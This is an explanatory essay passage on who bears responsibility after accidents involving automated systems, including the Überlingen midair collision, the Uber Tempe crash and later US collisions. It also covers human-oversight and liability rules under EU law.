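After an accident, investigators look for the causes so that others can prevent another one. A criminal court decides whether someone committed an offence, a civil court decides who has to pay, and an employer decides whether someone broke its rules. They can reach different conclusions about the same accident. For example, after the midair collision over Überlingen in 2002, investigators listed a controller's late instruction among the causes, and a court later convicted managers who had not been working that evening.

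### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren. A Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. By agreement, the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide controlled this airspace from Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events of that night in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

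Technicians in Zurich were changing the boundaries of the control sectors, a job they expected to take about six hours. At 21:13 UTC they began switching the workstations to a fallback mode. The main radar tracker kept running and could still detect conflicts, but it no longer supplied the controllers' screens. The screens now showed tracks from a backup system, which had no access to flight plans and so could not label aircraft automatically. They also lost the visual conflict alert, though an audible alert still worked through a separate loudspeaker.

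The audible alert was a poor substitute. The visual one appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft would come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, while the audible one sounded only when they were already that close. The two jets were closing at about 710 knots, so they would cover the last 6.5 miles in

6.5 / 710 × 3,600 ≈ 33 seconds.

The visual alert would therefore have come about 153 seconds before the collision, and the audible one 33 seconds before it.

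Two controllers were on duty, but at about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge, as was usual on quiet nights. Neither knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance into Friedrichshafen. The remaining controller, Peter Nielsen, had to handle the Airbus from one workstation and the two high-flying jets from another, which used a different radio frequency and showed the radar picture at a different scale.

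The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Nielsen refused at first because he needed them. He agreed a few minutes later, after the departing system manager told him the lines would be back in about 15 minutes and that a backup was available. But the backup had a fault, and trying to telephone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus took up much of his attention.

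| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, a neighbouring German centre |
| 116 | Karlsruhe makes the first of 11 unsuccessful attempts to telephone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | Nielsen starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but both descend |
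| 32 | The audible alert sounds once in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
| 29 | Nielsen repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but Nielsen does not hear the message |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. International rules were similarly unclear.

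The BFU believes that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if Nielsen had not already told them to descend. It also concludes that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well. Nielsen could not have known about the TCAS instructions. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had resolved the conflict and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew was calling him.

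Nielsen also didn't know that the visual alert was off. The written instructions did not explain how the work would affect the equipment, and an additional memorandum mentioned the fallback mode but not the loss of the alert. Neither controller had read the instructions, although both were required to. The screens showed no notice. Management had assigned a coordinator, who stayed near Nielsen's workstation, but Nielsen took him for another technician. Skyguide's safety department had not heard of the work, so nobody had assessed the risk.

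The company's procedure for daytime work with a single controller required that a supervisor monitor the traffic and that help be nearby. The night shift met neither condition. Managers had tolerated the arrangement for years, and the BFU lists their tolerance among the systemic causes, along with the contradictory rules on TCAS. It lists the late reaction in Zurich and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes.

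### The convictions of Skyguide managers

Nielsen never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed him to death in 2004. In September 2007, a court in Bülach tried eight other Skyguide employees for negligent homicide. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that the court gave three managers 12-month suspended sentences and fined a maintenance project leader 13,500 francs. The court acquitted the other four.

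Reports differ on the fine imposed over the 2002 collision. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives it as 150 francs, while DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports 13,500 francs and 90 days in jail. The figures are consistent if the penalty was a day fine, a common Swiss sentence, because 90 days at 150 francs a day comes to 13,500 francs.

The managers had largely blamed Nielsen. The judge, Rainer Hohler, said none of the accused could excuse themselves by saying that someone else could have prevented the disaster. According to Reuters (2007), he said all three managers had the authority to ensure that two controllers were present, and "a simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough".

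A second controller would very probably have helped, because one could have watched the high-altitude traffic while the other dealt with the Airbus. But the staffing question was slightly more complicated than the judge suggested, since the BFU recommended having at least two controllers always on duty, plus a third when the centre also handled approaches to Friedrichshafen, unless another unit took over those approaches.

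The verdict established that people who don't control traffic themselves can be criminally negligent in how they staff a control room. The court did not decide whether Nielsen had also been negligent. BFU did not decide this either, and states in its report that the report does not assign blame or liability. Readers can still mistake the report's list of causes for a finding of blame. Swissinfo, for example, describes it as attributing the accident largely to Skyguide's negligence.

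In 2014, a Swiss prosecutor used a published accident investigation report to charge an air traffic controller, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. The Bülach court acquitted the controller in 2016, four years after the report came out.

### Tempe: a guilty plea and an uncharged company

The only criminal case over the Tempe crash was against Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat supervising Uber's test car. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They also blamed Uber for removing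 the second employee from the car.

In her plea, Vasquez accepted criminal responsibility for endangering another person. Because there was no trial, no court examined how much of the death was due to her inattention and how much to Uber's software and supervision. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. No one could reasonably be expected to respond in the 0.2 seconds between the car's alert and the impact. But her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

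Prosecutors had decided four years earlier not to charge Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before and passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons in her letter and did not mention individual engineers or managers, although the Swiss court convicted individual managers. A decision not to prosecute does not mean that a company took reasonable care, and no civil court decided that question because Uber settled with the victim's family soon after the crash.

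### Washington: the government admits liability

In December 2025 the United States (2025) admitted, in answer to a lawsuit over the Washington collision, that it had owed the victims a duty of care, had breached it and had thereby caused the accident. It accepted liability "among other tortfeasors", meaning that others had also committed civil wrongs. Legally eligible families can therefore recover money from the government without proving that it was negligent.

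The government bases its admission of liability on the Army pilots' failure to see and avoid the jet, and says that the jet's pilots failed in the same way. It also concedes that the controller broke a rule, but does not give this breach as a reason for its liability. According to Good Morning America, the rule requires controllers to tell the second crew that traffic is converging and that visual separation is being applied. The government denied many other allegations, including that controllers failed to resolve the conflict alert.

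The NTSB's later finding begins instead with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to the approach path. A court may never rule on that decision, because the families are suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which exempts many government policy judgements. The government also says that some of their claims are outside the court's jurisdiction.

American Airlines argues that the families should seek redress from the government, not the airline, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge on D.C. mid-air crash cases tells lawyers to shut up*. *Feds Settle American Airlines Claims Over DC Midair Collision* (Chiem, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the airline and its regional affiliate PSA, which operated the flight, settled their claims for the government to share or cover any damages they might have to pay. The settlement resolved a dispute about costs between the defendants and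 left open who was at fault. The Independent's *Trial date set for deadliest US air disaster* reports that the trial is set for April 2027.

Governments can also pay without admitting liability. The United States did so in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. The Pentagon had cleared the ship's captain and crew.

### LaGuardia: discipline without a finding of cause

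The FAA is pursuing a case against two LaGuardia controllers because it believes they left about an hour before their shifts ended on the night of the runway collision. An unnamed source told CBS News that the agency considers this timecard fraud. Despite its headline, Jalopnik's *FAA Fires Two LaGuardia Controllers For Leaving Work Early Before Fatal Crash* reports only that the FAA is "moving to fire" them.

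Even if the FAA proves its case, that won't show that the absence of the two controllers who left contributed to the crash. Ryan points out that the NTSB has not determined whether staffing or workload played a role. The two controllers who stayed met the basic schedule for the midnight shift. But in Khaleej Times' *FAA moves to fire two controllers who left work* (2026), controllers say that colleagues would normally stay late or come in to help with so much traffic.

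One of those controllers said that many facilities had allowed early departures for years. Jalopnik, citing The New York Times, reports that supervisors commonly granted them as a reward to overworked staff. If early departures were also allowed at LaGuardia, the practice resembles the tolerated night breaks in Zurich. The Swiss court punished the managers who had allowed the breaks, whereas the FAA's known disciplinary action is against the people who left.

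### The person nearest the accident

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over an automated system. She calls this common pattern a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

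Tempe partly fits this description. Vasquez had full control of the brakes and chose not to watch the road, so blaming her was partly justified. The problem is that only she faced charges, although Uber had removed the second employee, delayed emergency braking and rarely checked the recordings of its operators. In Zurich, the court rejected the managers' defence, which would have made Nielsen a moral crumple zone.

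A different concern is that nobody may be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, so they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.

The accidents in this field offer little support for a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. The trackers at Zurich, Washington and LaGuardia followed rules that engineers had written. Uber's classifier was probably a trained model, but people decided to discard an object's history when its class changed and to delay the brakes. A gun detector that mistakes a bag of crisps for a weapon comes closer to such a gap, since nobody could have predicted that particular error. But false detections in general were predictable,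 and people chose both the threshold and who would receive the alerts. The harder problem is that many people each contribute a little to an accident, and none of them may seem blameworthy enough to punish.

### Control and knowledge

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argue that a person must have more than a nominal say in the use of force. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its surroundings. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

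Uber's car failed the first condition because it did not respond properly to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The second condition is useful for judging Zurich, where Nielsen was formally in control but lacked the knowledge he needed to exercise that control. He agreed to the telephone shutdown, but he did not know that the backup was faulty or that he had lost the visual alert. The technicians knew about the equipment but not about his workload. Managers had approved the maintenance and knew that one controller usually worked alone at night, but nobody had assessed the two together.

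The Patriot crew in Kuwait also had formal control. They decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval for every launch would not have changed the outcome.

### When should trained professionals answer for mistakes?

The NTSB tends to treat human error as a consequence of working conditions. At Washington, it traced the controller's choice of words to his workload, and his workload to the decision to combine two positions. This helps prevention because an agency can change staffing or equipment more reliably than it can stop people from making mistakes. In Tempe, however, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. US law keeps the agency's work separate from compensation by barring its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

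Others insist that trained people must answer for their own conduct. The Tempe prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Passengers and pedestrians cannot check whether an operator is paying attention, and blaming working conditions could excuse almost anyone. This argument also applies to managers, who are trained and paid to prevent accidents too and usually have more time to think than a controller does.

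Punishment can make a system less safe if it discourages people from reporting mistakes. The BFU found that some Zurich controllers distrusted Skyguide's internal reporting scheme because they suspected the company would use it to punish them. The scheme therefore failed as a confidential way of finding sources of error.

Under the principle of "just culture", defined in a 2014 European aviation regulation, front-line staff should not face punishment for actions or decisions that match their experience and training. The principle does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. By this standard, Nielsen would probably have deserved protection for his late instruction, but a driver watching television at the wheel would not. Leaving a shift early is harder to classify if supervisors routinely allowed it. Of these positions, just culture is the most convincing guide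 to individual blame, but it needs a counterpart for managers, whose negligence may consist of tolerating a bad arrangement for years.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that apply before any accident happens. It divides them between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The strictest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

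Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

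If a road tunnel used a camera system based on machine learning to warn its operator about stopped cars, the system's provider would have to state how accurate the system is and build in a way to override it. The tunnel company would have to train the operator and make sure he or she has the support to respond.

The Act originally required most duties for high-risk AI systems to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the oversight duties do not yet apply in December 2026.

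Even then, they will reach few of the systems in this field directly. The Act exempts military systems. For cars and civil aviation, it mostly works by requiring the EU to take its standards into account in later rules for those sectors. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention gun detection in schools. A classical radar tracker may not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

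### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats both classical and learned software as a product, whether the maker sells it on a device or provides it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

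An injured person must show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for example through an update or because they failed to supply a necessary security update.

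Proving a defect in complex software can be very hard for an outsider, so courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The rule on shared causes is especially important for alerting systems, because it says that a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury. If a software error delayed a conflict alert by 20 seconds and the controller then gave a poor instruction, the manufacturer could not reduce the victims' compensation by blaming the controller, although it might be able to recover part of the money from the controller's employer. At least in civil cases, this makes it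 harder for a manufacturer to use the operator as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure.

The directive would have helped less with the main failure in Zurich, because leaving one controller alone and disconnecting the main tracker during maintenance are not product defects. The victims might have argued that a workstation is defective if it does not warn of a missing conflict alert. Claims about staffing would still have depended on national negligence law.

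### Can a rule requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms (not the Green who criticised the Tempe report), reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. A policy can therefore legitimise a flawed system by adding a human reviewer who makes it look safe without correcting its faults. These policies also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

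Uber's reliance on a lone operator supports his objection, because having her in the car made it seem acceptable to delay braking and switch off Volvo's safety system.

One can reply that human oversight often works. In San Diego, a controller told a jet to abort its landing after an alert, and en route controllers sort false alerts from true ones every day. Much of Green's evidence comes from decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the reviewer may never learn that a decision was wrong, whereas a controller often sees within a minute whether two aircraft are separating. The AI Act also requires risk management, testing and adequate accuracy, so human oversight is not its only safeguard.

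These replies show that oversight can be worthwhile, but it still needs to be tested. The Act requires overseers to be competent and well supported but sets no minimum success rate for them, so Green's demand for evidence is reasonable. A simulator trial with unexpected conflicts would be one way to meet it. His objection is a weaker argument for removing the human reviewer, because the system would keep the same flaws and there would be one less chance to catch them.

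### Dividing the duties for one conflict alert

Consider a control centre like the one in Zurich, with a conflict alert and a night shift. Each duty needs one named person with the authority and information to carry it out:

| Duty | Who answers for it | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor coverage | Head of engineering | Find out where tracks are missing or unreliable, and tell the operations staff |
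| Alert thresholds | Head of safety | Set them using recorded traffic, and review missed and unwanted alerts |
| Staffing | Centre manager | Keep enough controllers in the room, including during breaks |
| Response | Controller on duty | Act on an alert, or decide for a good reason that no action is needed |
| Notice of degraded operation | Shift supervisor | Tell controllers and neighbouring centres before equipment goes out of service |

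The software's manufacturer is responsible for providing an automatic on-screen notice when the alert is unavailable, and an audible alert that continues until a controller acknowledges it. BFU recommended that Zurich have both. Someone also needs to be responsible for the supervisor's duties at night. In Zurich, the senior controller took over some of these duties after the supervisor went home, but had no training for them.

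Now suppose that engineers want to disconnect the visual alert for six hours. The head of safety first works out whether the audible alert gives enough time. If a controller needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, the radio exchange takes 11 seconds, and an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs 40 seconds to get 1,000 feet below the other, the total is

10 + 11 + 40 = 61 seconds.

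At the Überlingen closing speed, the visual alert would leave 92 seconds to spare, but the audible alert would come 28 seconds too late. The centre therefore has to treat the conflict alert as unavailable during the work. The centre manager must either keep a second controller at the screens or postpone the work, and must sign the decision so that one person considers the equipment and the staffing together.

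If the manager leaves one controller alone despite the calculation, the manager is responsible for that decision, even if a more attentive controller might have noticed the conflict. If the manager provides two controllers but the supervisor does not tell them that the alert is off, the supervisor is responsible for not telling them. If the controllers know that the alert is off and have time to watch the traffic, but both watch a film instead, they are responsible for missing the conflict. More than one person may have failed on the same night, and each is still responsible for their own failure.
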